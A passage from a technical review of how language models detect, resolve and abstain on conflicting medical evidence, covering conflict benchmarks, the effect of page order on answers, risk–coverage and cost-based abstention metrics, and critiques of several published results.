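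The models noticed some kind of conflict in 85.5% of the substantive cases (34.9% plus 50.6%), but in more than a third of all cases they accepted an explanation for the opposed findings that the reviewers had not accepted.

Results on a simpler task fit this reading. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tested only whether systems could recognise that at least one document supports a claim and at least one contradicts it. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right on 93.5% of 2,293 items. Most of those items come from general knowledge, and many of the conflicts are false statements planted in the text, so they are probably easier to spot than a disagreement between two abstracts. A high score for detecting conflict is also weak evidence that a system can explain it.

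### Agreement with the reference conclusion

The second and third tasks make apparent conflicts easier because the question now names the relevant condition, so the models only need to find the study that matches it. For example, the question asks how oxLDL affects cytochrome c in muscle cells from the human aorta. For substantive conflicts, the models must choose the conclusion with better support, and their scores on these fell sharply.

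The table shows results for models that received the correct evidence state and instructions for handling it. The last column covers failed answers on substantive conflicts and gives the share in which the model chose no main conclusion.

| Model | Agreement, compatible | Agreement, substantive | Failures with no choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.72% | 12.31% | 78.95% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 89.31% | 4.10% | 89.30% |
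| Gemma-3-27B | 83.68% | 7.44% | 80.89% |
| MedGemma-27B | 85.62% | 10.64% | 80.77% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 91.88% | 9.62% | 74.18% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 95.14% | 13.46% | 63.30% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 96.39% | 19.10% | 39.78% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.29% | 33.85% | 31.59% |

Agreement on substantive conflicts ranged from 4.10% to 33.85%, even though the models didn't have to identify the conflict themselves. Telling the models the state and the rule raised the average only from 12.9% to 13.8%.

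The reasoning settings probably lowered some models' scores. GPT-6.1 Terra ran with reasoning switched off, and Gemini 3.6 Flash ran with minimal reasoning. Extra reasoning could help a model weigh a randomised trial against laboratory studies. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash reached only 13.46% with its default reasoning, but this doesn't show how the other two models would do with more reasoning.

The scores also depend on which model judges the answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash graded all of them, including its own. When Gemini 3.6 Flash regraded 144 answers on substantive conflicts, it judged that 23.6% agreed with the reference, compared with 14.6% for DeepSeek. Both judges found much less agreement on these conflicts than on compatible evidence, but the nine-point gap between the judges is large compared with most of the differences between models in the table.

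Across all eight models, 862 answers matched the reference and 5,376 did not. According to an automatic diagnosis of the failed answers, the models chose no main conclusion in 3,718 cases, chose a different conclusion that one of the supplied sources supported in 815, and misunderstood the evidence in only 80. Most of the rest did not fit any specific category.

When a model committed to a conclusion backed by a source, it agreed with the reference in 862 of 1,677 cases (51%), with Gemini 3.6 Flash at 55% and GPT-6.1 Terra at 45%. Either the models weigh evidence poorly, or the reference is often not much better than the alternative. The totals don't show which explanation is right, but individual cases offer some clues.

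### Choosing a side or reporting the dispute

For a substantive conflict, the benchmark requires an answer to give one preferred conclusion, a reason for it, and an acknowledgement of the opposing evidence. An answer fails if it lists the findings without ranking them. It also fails if it declines to choose, which the judge's instructions rule out "even if scientifically defensible".

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) take almost the opposite view in *DRAGged into Conflicts*. Their test uses 458 queries with web search results, and experts labelled the reason for any conflict between the results. The system should prefer newer results when others are out of date, and ignore sources that are wrong. But when opinions or research outcomes conflict, such as on whether fasting benefits people with diabetes, it should summarise each side of the debate neutrally.

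Suppose a randomised trial found fewer strokes with veltorin, while an observational study of similar patients found more. Reviewers consider the trial stronger and set the reference answer to "veltorin lowers the risk of stroke". The two policies would score these answers very differently:

| Answer | Must choose a side | Must report the debate |
|---|---|---|
| A trial found fewer strokes and an observational study found more, so it is unclear whether veltorin helps. | fails | passes |
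| Veltorin probably lowers the risk, because the randomised trial is stronger evidence, although an observational study found the opposite. | passes | may fail, because it favours one side |
| Veltorin lowers the risk of stroke. | fails, because it omits the opposing study | fails |

The third answer's conclusion matches the reference, so it would pass the benchmark's third task despite failing the second. The real models often produced answers like this. Of the 862 answers that matched the reference, 437 failed at least one behavioural requirement.

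Models seem to be much better at describing a debate than at settling one. In the test by Cattan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning followed the policy on 36.2% of the queries with conflicting opinions or research, and on 87.9% when the prompt named the type of conflict. In the benchmark, naming the evidence state and the rule raised the share of answers with the required behaviour from 5.0% to 15.1%. The gap is large, although the comparison is rough because the models and questions differ.

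There are good reasons to require a system to choose between conflicting findings. A doctor or patient eventually has to act, and may be less able to weigh the studies than a system that has read them. A neutral summary can also suggest that two sides are evenly matched when one is a large trial and the other a preliminary experiment. In one benchmark item, a randomised trial conflicted with preliminary evidence, and models often mentioned the trial only among the limitations of their answer. Rewarding neutrality would do little to discourage this, and could also encourage unnecessary hedging. Cattan and colleagues found that models often expressed uncertainty or listed several possible answers even when the sources agreed.

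The reference answers are the first reason not to force a choice. One benchmark item asks about colorectal cancer and 677TT, a variant of the MTHFR gene. The reference answer is that the variant is linked to a higher risk. Gemini 3.6 Flash chose a lower risk, citing a meta-analysis and a review among the supplied abstracts.

Pooled studies mostly favour Gemini's answer. *Meta Analysis of Methylenetetrahydrofolate Reductase (MTHFR) C677T polymorphism* finds that the variant may be associated with a lower risk, and cites three earlier meta-analyses with odds ratios of 0.83, 0.85 and 0.93 (values below 1 mean a lower risk). Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the link*, also report a lower risk in Asian and mixed-race populations, but a higher risk in Indian ones. If ancestry explains the difference, the findings don't actually conflict, and neither "higher" nor "lower" is a complete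 answer.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B listed the opposing findings on the same item and did not choose a direction. It also failed, although its answer may be the most useful of the three to a reader whose ancestry is unknown. This item shows that disagreement with the reference is not always a medical error, though one item can't show how many references are doubtful. Zhang, Ma and colleagues accept that other conclusions can have some support in highly disputed cases.

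Pressure to choose can also make the rest of the answer worse. When the models received the evidence state and the rule, the share of answers on substantive conflicts whose claims were properly supported by the abstracts fell from 75.2% to 71.4%, and the share that stayed consistent throughout fell from 67.2% to 61.2%. Some models gave unsupported reasons for their choice, and others retracted it when listing the limitations.

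The prompt prohibited "quality rankings", which may have made the task harder because a model could interpret this as a ban on comparing the strength of studies. When the team tested clearer wording on 100 questions with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the number of answers that agreed with the reference rose from six to nine. This increase could easily be due to chance, so the original wording probably explains little of the failure.

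The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because the benchmark keeps only items on which reviewers found one conclusion clearly better supported. It is fair to expect a system to prefer that conclusion. Some of these items might count as supported or refuted, rather than conflicting, under a definition that weighs all the evidence together. But when two trials of similar size and quality disagree, neither conclusion is better supported, and an evaluation that requires a choice rewards guessing.

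A test set can allow for this by recording the right action for each item. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) labels its conflict items by whether a responsible system should answer directly, explain the disagreement or abstain. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system that can also choose to look for more evidence when sources disagree, instead of keeping or revising its conclusion.

Evaluators can also score the parts of an answer separately. One score would record whether the answer reports the disagreement, and another whether it states a preference and gives a reason found in the sources. Agreement with a reference would count only where reviewers could rank the evidence. The second veltorin answer would then get credit for both reporting the disagreement and judging the evidence, and the first would lose credit only for the judgement.

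### Measuring disclosure claim by claim

Automatic scores for disclosure have their own problems. Many systems for checking long answers count a claim as supported if any document supports it, so the claim "veltorin lowers the risk of stroke" would get full credit despite the opposing study. Liu and colleagues instead compare each claim with each document. Their first score is the share of claims that have both supporting and contradicting documents. The second averages this ratio over all claims:

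conflict ratio = contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents).

Lower is better for both scores. The plain veltorin claim has a ratio of 0.5 because one study supports it and one contradicts it. If nine documents support a claim and one contradicts it, the ratio is 0.1.

The ratio can depend on how the system splits the answer into claims, even though the answer is equally honest either way. Take the sentence "a trial found fewer strokes and an observational study found more". If the system keeps it whole, each study supports part of it. Liu and colleagues count partial support as support, so the ratio is 0. If the system splits the sentence in two, a judge may decide that each half has one study for it and one against, which gives a ratio of 0.5.

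This may explain why instructions to report disagreement had little effect in their tests. GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 100 short reports from conflicting web pages, and on average 51.3% of its claims had evidence on both sides. Detailed instructions to hedge, name sources and point out conflicts lowered this only to 50.2%. For Qwen3-32B, the share rose from 53.9% to 55.8%. The models may have ignored the instructions, but they may also have written more sentences of the form "source A reports this", which the score penalises individually.

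The ratio also gives every document the same weight, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so nine weak web pages can outweigh one good trial. In one of their examples, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it. After receiving feedback about conflicts in the sources, the model switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking pages described chewing gum as illegal.

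### When the order of documents changes the answer

The order of the documents has nothing to do with the evidence, so it should not affect the label. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset that makes this easy to test. Each of its 920 items has a yes-or-no health question, an answer based on scientific evidence, and two web pages that take opposite sides. One page is therefore right and the other wrong, unlike in a dispute between two sound studies, so it is reasonable to expect the system to choose.

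Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, ran six small open models on all 920 items under five conditions:

| Documents in the prompt | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.824 |
| Correct page only | 0.916 |
| Incorrect page only | 0.425 |
| Both, correct page first | 0.825 |
| Both, correct page second | 0.714 |

Accuracy fell by 11 points when the correct page moved from first to second place. Even with the correct page first, the models did no better than with no documents, so the incorrect page cancelled the benefit of the correct one.

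The right answer is "no" for 73.5% of the items, so a program that always answered "no" would exceed the models' mean accuracy when the correct page came second.

Between 11.4% and 25.2% of a model's answers changed when the pages swapped places. Because the questions have only two possible answers, each change turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. If f is the share of answers that change and d is the drop in accuracy, then (f + d)/2 of the answers go from right to wrong and (f − d)/2 go from wrong to right. Applied to the published rates, this gives approximate counts for each model:

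| Model | Accuracy, correct page first | Accuracy, correct page second | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.705 | 0.615 | 231 | 157 | 74 |
| Meditron3-8B | 0.785 | 0.713 | 152 | 109 | 43 |
| Phi-4 | 0.847 | 0.653 | 232 | 205 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.866 | 0.729 | 154 | 140 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.911 | 0.759 | 152 | 146 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.836 | 0.815 | 105 | 62 | 43 |

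Much of this instability does not show up in the drop in accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B lost only two points, which could be chance, yet 105 of its 920 answers depended on the order. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 changed almost the same number of answers, but Phi-4 lost more than twice as much accuracy because nearly all its changes were from correct to incorrect.

When reversing the order of the pages changes a model's answer, one of the two answers is wrong. On average, 18.6% of answers changed, so these cases account for 9.3 percentage points of the 23% average error rate across the two orders. About 40% of the errors would therefore have been correct answers if the pages had been in the opposite order.

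The models' confidence could be very high in both page orders. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" when the correct page came first and "no" when it came second, each time with a probability of almost 100%. A rule that abstains only when confidence is low would have allowed both answers.

Putting the best source first would not reliably solve the problem, because a real system doesn't know in advance which page is correct, and the order affects models differently. In the original tests of HealthContradict, GPT-4o reached 94.5% accuracy with the correct page first and 81.1% with it second, but Qwen2.5-7B and a small biomedical model did better with the correct page second. Meditron3-8B scored almost the same in both orders in those tests (79.6% and 79.8%), but Han and colleagues found a seven-point gap for the same model. They wrapped the prompts in a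 chat format where a model had one, which may explain the difference.

The 920 items also cover only 81 distinct questions, with about 11 pairs of pages for each. Results for the same question are likely to be similar, so the evidence is less precise than it would be with 920 independent questions. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" and could not answer that the pages conflict. Two of them had reasoning switched off. The study measures how page order influences a yes-or-no answer, and a system that can choose "conflicting" might be more stable.

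### A swap test for evidence states

The same method works for any system that reads several passages at once. An evaluator runs each claim twice, first with the passages in their original order and then with the order reversed, and counts how many labels change. The test needs no gold labels, because a change is an error whichever label is right. A hospital could run it on its own questions before paying experts to label anything.

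Three details affect the result:

- Some models give different answers to identical prompts. Running the original order twice shows how many labels change for this reason, and only changes beyond that number count against the order.
- A claim with four passages has 24 possible orders, and reversing them tests only one alternative. A few random orders would catch more changes.
- The report should show which labels replaced which. A change from "conflicting" to "supporting" hides a dispute from the reader, while a change from "partly supporting" to "supporting" loses a condition.

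If 10% of labels change in a test of 200 different claims, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. A low rate of change does not prove that the labels are right, since a system that labels every claim "supporting" would have a rate of zero. Evaluators should therefore report the rate next to recall for each evidence state.

A system can avoid the problem by judging each passage separately and combining the labels with a fixed rule, so that order makes no difference. Shao's system does this by taking the highest scores. Liu and colleagues also judge documents one at a time, and they note that models given all the documents together often merge or overlook contradictory details. The drawback is the number of judgements, since checking ten claims against ten documents requires 100.

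Separate judgements can reveal that two studies disagree, but the system must still compare the studies to find out whether their conditions explain the disagreement. One option is to tabulate each study's patients, doses, outcomes and findings first. Zhang, Ma and colleagues had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B make such a table, then gave it the table together with the abstracts. Its agreement with the reference averaged 64.9% across the four evidence states, compared with 66.4% for the same instructions without the table, and it generated 2.4 times as much text. The model may have extracted the conditions correctly but failed to use them, so a future test should score the table separately from the answer.

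## Scoring abstention

A system can withhold a claim when the sources conflict or don't address it. An evaluation has to count both the errors this prevents and the correct answers it keeps from readers.

### Insufficient evidence and the decision to withhold

A system can withhold a claim because the evidence is insufficient, as with veltorin and ibuprofen, or because the judge may be wrong. For example, if a judge labels a badly worded trial report "supporting" but gives that label only a 55% chance of being right, the system may withhold the claim even though the evidence is sufficient.

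*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) separates a verdict of "not enough information" from abstention. That verdict can be right or wrong like any other, and a confidence threshold then determines whether the system gives a verdict or abstains. Shao's system doesn't make this distinction, because it omits any claim with too little support.

Coverage depends on whether "not enough information" counts as a verdict or an abstention. In HealthFC, 56% of the claims have this label. A perfect system that reports it as a verdict has 100% coverage, but one that abstains on those claims has 44%. Papers should therefore state how they count this label.

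### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

Suppose a system receives N items, gives a verdict on A of them and gets E of those wrong. Then

coverage = A / N

selective risk = E / A.

Most systems attach a confidence score to each verdict and abstain if it falls below a threshold. A higher threshold lowers coverage, and if the scores are any good, it lowers selective risk too. The risk–coverage curve plots the risk at each level of coverage. Here is the curve for ten invented claims, which the system answers in order of confidence:

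| Coverage | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the added claim | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| Selective risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 29% | 25% | 33% | 40% |

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. With ten points, it is roughly the average of the bottom row, or 0.19. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the expected risk would be 40% at every coverage and the area would be 0.40. Even a perfect ranking would give about 0.11, because the system still gets four claims wrong. The area therefore reflects the error rate as well as the quality of the ranking. It also weights all coverage levels equally, including those nobody would use, such as 10%.

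These measures don't show whether the system withheld the right items. For that, an evaluator needs a gold decision on which items to withhold:

abstention precision = correct abstentions / all abstentions

abstention recall = correct abstentions / all items that the system should withhold.

The gold decision on whether a system should abstain can depend on whether the evidence is adequate or on whether the system's answer would have been wrong. The two standards give different answers when a system guesses correctly from poor evidence. The first is better for a tool that is supposed to report what its sources establish.

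### The cost rule

Selective risk alone can't determine how often a system should abstain, since a system that answers one easy question and withholds everything else has a risk of zero. The choice depends on costs. Let p be the probability that a verdict is wrong, C<sub>e</sub> the cost of an error and C<sub>a</sub> the cost of abstaining, and suppose that a correct verdict costs nothing. Answering then has an expected cost of p × C<sub>e</sub>, and abstaining costs C<sub>a</sub>. The system should answer only if

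p × C<sub>e</sub> < C<sub>a</sub>, or p < C<sub>a</sub> / C<sub>e</sub>.

If an error is as bad as 20 abstentions, the system should answer only when the chance of error is below 5%.

Now compare two systems on 100 claims. System A answers 90 and gets nine wrong, so its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 10%. System B answers 60 and gets three wrong, so its coverage is 60% and its risk is 5%. Their total costs are

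A: 9C<sub>e</sub> + 10C<sub>a</sub>

B: 3C<sub>e</sub> + 40C<sub>a</sub>.

B has six fewer errors and 30 more abstentions, so it is better only if 6C<sub>e</sub> > 30C<sub>a</sub>, which means that an error must cost more than five abstentions. The table sets the cost of one abstention at 1:

| Cost of an error | System A | System B | Withholding everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 46 | 100 |
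| 5 | 55 | 55 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| 20 | 190 | 100 | 100 |

If an error is weighted more than ten times as heavily as an abstention, abstaining on every claim is better than using system A. Above 20 times, it is also better than using system B. The 95% intervals for risk are 5% to 18% for A and 2% to 14% for B, so the difference between them could be due to chance. A real comparison would need more than 100 claims.

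The penalty for abstaining must be above zero. Abdaljalil and colleagues assume a larger penalty for a false "supports" than for a false "refutes", and no penalty for abstaining. Under those assumptions, a system should withhold every verdict that has any chance of being wrong. This ranking of penalties can justify a cautious design but isn't enough to set a threshold.

The rule also needs a realistic estimate of p. Han and colleagues tested models that answered yes-or-no health questions from web pages. The average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy was about 6 percentage points when they received only the correct page, but 46 points when they received only the incorrect one. A threshold based on the models' confidence would therefore let through many more errors than intended when the search returns an incorrect page.

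### Why the empty-evidence test is too easy

Shao tests abstention separately, using the questions and draft claims from the main test but no evidence. The gold action is "abstain" for all 314 development items and all 319 test items.

| System | Correct on the empty-evidence test |
|---|---|
| States every available claim | 0% |
| Plain score thresholds | 100% |
| Complete system | 100% |
| Any program that always abstains | 100% |

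When there are no passages, every support score falls below the threshold, so the system abstains without judging any evidence. A rule that abstains whenever the evidence field is empty would also score 100%, and it would never abstain on the main test. This rule uses the same shortcut Kumar found in SciFact.

The test is still worth running because some systems would fail it, as GPT-4o sometimes did in Kumar's study. But recognising that a relevant passage doesn't settle the question is harder. Shao agrees that measuring this ability would require separate data with naturally occurring cases.

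### What a harder test needs

A harder test needs evidence that is relevant but inadequate. For the claim that veltorin lowers the risk of stroke, one version of an item could include a trial that counted strokes, and another could include a trial that measured only blood pressure. Both passages mention the drug and the right patients, so a system can't tell them apart by word overlap. Experts should confirm that the second passage neither supports nor refutes the claim.

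The test also has to mix these items with answerable ones. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Worlds*, show why, using general rather than medical questions. In their version of one test set, FaithEval, abstaining is always the correct response, so a method's accuracy equals its abstention rate. The table compares three methods that use GPT-5.1 on this set and on MIRAGE, where plain prompting is usually right:

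| Method | FaithEval, accuracy | MIRAGE, abstentions | MIRAGE, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 5.1% | 0.6% | 91.3% |
| Sufficient Context, which scores whether the evidence is enough | 70.7% | 49.6% | 44.7% |
| Twin Worlds | 70.1% | 0.5% | 93.0% |

Sufficient Context looks best on FaithEval, but on MIRAGE it withholds half of its answers and is less than half as accurate as plain prompting. The method Nguyen and colleagues propose avoids this. It replaces the names in the question and passages with invented ones, usually in three versions, and checks whether the answer changes to match. If it doesn't, the model may be relying on memory instead of the passages, and the system abstains.

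A mixed test should report results for answerable and unanswerable items separately. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, do this with 744 questions on mathematics, history and science. Some come in pairs that differ only by a missing piece of information. The results for Qwen3-4B show what a single score would hide:

| Version of the model | Answerable, correct | Unanswerable, correct | False abstentions | Overall |
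|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% | 66.9% |
| Instruction to abstain if the question is unanswerable | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 81.9% |
| After training on one unanswerable problem | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% | 86.6% |

Training raised the overall score by almost 20 points, but the size of the gain depends on the share of questions that are answerable. That share is about 46% in the test, judging from the overall scores. If it were 95%, the original model would give the right response 88.4% of the time and the trained one 87.1%. The version with the instruction would score 89.5%, since the instruction barely lowers the score on answerable questions. A medical service should therefore estimate how often its searches return inadequate evidence before it chooses between these systems.

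### One gold label in the SciFact results

Abdaljalil and colleagues tested abstention on medical and scientific claims from SciFact and questions from PubMedQA. A language model first splits each claim into conditions, usually two to four, and marks the critical ones. A smaller model then scores how strongly each evidence sentence supports or contradicts each condition. For SciFact, the verdict is "refutes" if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, "supports" if it supports every critical condition, and "not enough information" otherwise.

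The confidence score is the largest gap between the best support score and the best contradiction score for any critical condition. A condition that scores 0.90 for support and 0.85 for contradiction has a gap of 0.05, the same as one that scores 0.05 and 0. The score therefore can't distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of relevant evidence, as Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge. A lack of relevant evidence also gives the lowest confidence, even though "not enough information" is then almost certainly the right verdict.

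One study ran the pipeline with six language models and concluded that abstention affects reliability more than the choice of model does. On SciFact, accuracy ranged only from 0.395 to 0.405 across the models, while the published selective risk fell from about 0.60 at full coverage to about 0.51 at 80% coverage.

However, the SciFact scores in the February 2026 version of the paper fit a test in which every item has the same gold label. Suppose there are three possible labels but only one occurs, and the system predicts it for a share a of the items. Its precision on that label is 1, because no item has any other gold label, and its recall is a. The F1 is 2a / (1 + a) for that label and zero for the other two, so

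macro-F1 = 2a / (3(1 + a)).

| Run on SciFact | Accuracy | Macro-F1 by the formula | Published macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.400 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Mistral Large | 0.405 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Evidence check switched off | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The formula matches the published scores exactly for five of the six models and to within 0.001 for the sixth. The last row is the clearest evidence, because a system with perfect accuracy can have a macro-F1 of 0.333 only if just one of the three labels occurred. The score would be 0.667 with two labels and 1 with all three.

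That label must be "not enough information", because the system defaults to it when the evidence check is off. Abdaljalil and colleagues call this run degenerate and explain that the default matches the majority label. But the default can be right every time only if every claim has that label. SciFact contains all three labels, and only 37% of its claims are labeled "not enough information", so something probably went wrong when the team loaded or selected the data.

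The SciFact results therefore don't support the paper's conclusion. Every "supports" or "refutes" verdict counts as an error, so accuracy is the share of claims that the pipeline labelled "not enough information". The six models have similar scores because they produced this label equally often. In another run, accuracy fell to zero because forcing the system to give a definite answer ruled out the only label that could be correct. The paper wrongly treats this drop as proof that abstention controls errors.

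### Withholding answers on PubMedQA

The PubMedQA results don't have this problem, but they don't show a benefit from moderate abstention either:

| Model | Risk at full coverage | Risk at 90% | Risk at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 0.440 | 0.451 | 0.463 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.515 | 0.542 | 0.560 |
| DeepSeek | 0.560 | 0.575 | 0.590 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.600 | 0.633 | 0.619 |
| Mistral Large | 0.625 | 0.651 | 0.663 |
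| GPT-5.2 | 0.650 | 0.675 | 0.656 |

For all six models, withholding the least confident 10% or 20% of answers made the remaining answers slightly worse. These differences are small enough to be chance, but the 21-point gap between the best and worst models at full coverage is too large to be. At these coverage levels, the choice of model matters more than abstention.

The published risk-coverage curves seem to be wrong. The areas under them are lower than the risks at full coverage, which would normally mean that abstention helps at lower coverage. But when the team switched off the evidence check on PubMedQA, every item should have had the same minimal confidence, so a threshold could only keep all the items or none. Accuracy was 17.5%, so abstention couldn't have reduced the risk below 0.825, yet the published risk at 80% coverage is 0.660 and the area is 0.413.

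A straight line from zero risk at zero coverage to a risk of 0.825 at full coverage would give both numbers, since its height at 80% coverage is 0.8 × 0.825 = 0.660 and the area under it is half of 0.825, or about 0.413. The forced-answer run on SciFact has a similar problem. All its answers were wrong, so the area should be 1, but the published values are 0.843 and 0.833. Including a point at zero risk and zero coverage makes any system look better, and could account for most of the apparent fall in risk on SciFact.

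Evaluators can check a risk–coverage curve for this error by giving all items the same confidence, which should produce a flat line.

### Exam questions with a missing detail

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedAbstain, a benchmark of medical questions. It uses 1,007 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank. Each question has four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one without a key detail, and one with both changes. GPT-4.1-mini chose and removed the details. The benchmark has no retrieved passages, so it measures whether a model detects missing patient information.

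The table shows results for MedQA when models received no worked examples and no instruction to reason step by step:

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy with the option to abstain | Abstentions, complete question | Abstentions, detail removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.3% | 38.1% | 38.2% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.1% | 54.8% | 13.1% | 21.4% |
| Phi-4 | 69.1% | 67.0% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
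| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 80.0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 and the three other OpenAI models in the study never abstained on MedQA in any setting. This may be partly due to the prompt, which instructs the model to make its "best effort" and select the correct answer.

Machcha and colleagues treat a higher abstention rate as better, but this makes sense only for questions that lack an essential detail. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 38.2% of the complete questions, and removing the detail raised this by only 11 points. The option to abstain lowered its errors from 45.7% to 23.7% of all complete questions, so it was worth having if an error is more than 1.7 times as bad as an abstention.

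The incomplete questions can't be scored this way, because they keep their original answers as gold labels. A model that sensibly abstains loses accuracy, while a lucky guess gains it. Human annotators therefore reviewed 49 incomplete questions and the decisions of Qwen models on them:

| Annotators' decision | Model abstained | Model answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 5 | 33 | 38 |
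| Answer | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 7 | 42 | 49 |

Abstention precision is 5 of 7 (71%) and recall is 5 of 38 (13%). Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily but often fails to abstain when it should. The low recall is clear, but the precision is below the 78% expected from abstaining at random, since abstaining was right for 78% of the questions. The model abstained on 13% of the questions that called for it and on 18% of those that did not. With only seven abstentions, these rates are no evidence that the model could tell the two groups of questions apart.

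The study also measures uncertainty with conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers rather than a single answer. The evaluator uses 30% of the questions to find a cut-off at which the set contains the correct answer about 90% of the time, then applies it to the rest. A system could use these sets to decide when to abstain, answering if the set contains exactly one answer and abstaining otherwise. The 90% rate is guaranteed only if the new questions resemble those used to find the cut-off.

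The sets generally grew when Machcha and colleagues added the option to abstain, which they interpret as greater uncertainty. But some of this growth comes from having one more option to include. In one setting, GPT-4.1-nano's sets contained all five options before the change and all six after it, so its uncertainty was at the maximum both times.

### Ranking answers by more than confidence

Confidence can be a poor guide to which answers to withhold. When the models of Han and colleagues received only an incorrect page, answering just the most confident quarter of questions gave slightly lower accuracy than answering all of them. The team therefore combined confidence with an estimate of risk:

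score = (1 − α) × c − α × r,

where c is the model's confidence, r is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong despite high confidence, and α sets the balance between them. The system answers the items with the highest scores. With α at 0.5, as in the main tests, an answer with a confidence of 0.99 and a risk of 0.80 scores 0.095. Another with a confidence of 0.80 and a risk of 0.10 scores 0.35, so the system would answer it first.

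A simple classifier estimates r from the model's confidence and from numerical representations of the question and pages. It learns from earlier answers that were wrong with a confidence above 0.7. The table gives the average changes in accuracy among the answered questions, in percentage points:

| Share answered | Incorrect page only: confidence vs. answering all | Incorrect page only: new score vs. confidence | Both pages, incorrect first: confidence vs. answering all | Both pages, incorrect first: new score vs. confidence |
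|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | −1.2 | +7.2 | +5.9 | +3.6 |
| 50% | −0.9 | +20.4 | +7.6 | +10.4 |
| 25% | −2.1 | +33.4 | +9.7 | +14.4 |

Han and colleagues call this a conflict-aware score, but the classifier predicts confident errors whatever their cause. The largest gains came when the models saw only one page, so there was no conflict between sources to detect.

Abstention can greatly improve accuracy and still leave a high error rate. Given only the incorrect page, Llama-3.1-8B answered 24% of the test questions at the strictest setting, and its accuracy on them rose from 30% to 64%. Since 36% of those answers were wrong, the cost rule favors withholding all of them if an error is worse than about three abstentions.

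The main obstacle to using the score is that Han and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model and evidence condition. The classifier for incorrect pages learned only from cases in which the page was incorrect, but a real system doesn't know whether it has found a bad page. The team also tried a classifier that learned from drops in confidence relative to the correct page, instead of from the errors themselves. A useful way to compare them is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

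| Evidence | Confidence alone | Trained on errors in the same condition | Trained on drops in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect page only | 0.478 | 0.718 | 0.460 |
| Both pages, incorrect first | 0.655 | 0.725 | 0.581 |

The classifier trained on drops in confidence ranks answers worse than confidence alone in both conditions. Many of the 920 items share a question, and the team trained on 80% of the items. Unless the split kept all the items for a question together, the better classifier could have learned which questions a model tends to get wrong, an advantage it would lose in practice. A fairer test would use new questions and a single classifier trained on a mix of good, bad and conflicting pages.

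### Requiring a quotation before answering

Another way to decide what to withhold is to require evidence that a program can check. In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) tested this on the abstracts of 200 randomised cancer trials. Three models judged whether each trial admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease (cancer that has spread), both or neither. They could also answer "unclear", which counted as abstention. Each model judged every abstract six times, giving only a label three times and a label with a verbatim quotation the other three.

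| Model | Coverage, label only | Coverage with quotation | Macro-F1, label only | Macro-F1 with quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 84.3% | 0.910 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 92.8% | 0.933 | 0.945 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 94.5% | 0.828 | 0.777 |

Macro-F1 here covers only the answered items. The quotation requirement made all three models abstain slightly more often, but it didn't consistently improve their answers. Most of Gemini's lost coverage came from invalid outputs, which rose from 1.5% to 5.0%, rather than from abstentions. An evaluation should count the two separately, because better formatting could recover the invalid outputs.

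A real quotation doesn't necessarily support the label. The quotations matched the abstract word for word in 83.3% to 91.2% of runs, but a second model given only the label and the quotation classified 48.0% to 78.8% of the predictions as supported. A system could withhold the remaining predictions. With Gemini as the second model, this raised Claude's macro-F1 from 0.777 to 0.917 and kept 73.5% of its predictions. For Gemini's own predictions, the same filter raised macro-F1 only from 0.945 to 0.951 and kept 59.0%. The filter is therefore much more useful for a model that makes many errors.

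Plain accuracy hides such differences because it counts an abstention as an error. Without the quotation requirement, GPT-5.2 and Claude were both right on 78.5% of the trials by majority vote over the three runs. Combining this with the coverage figures gives an approximate breakdown:

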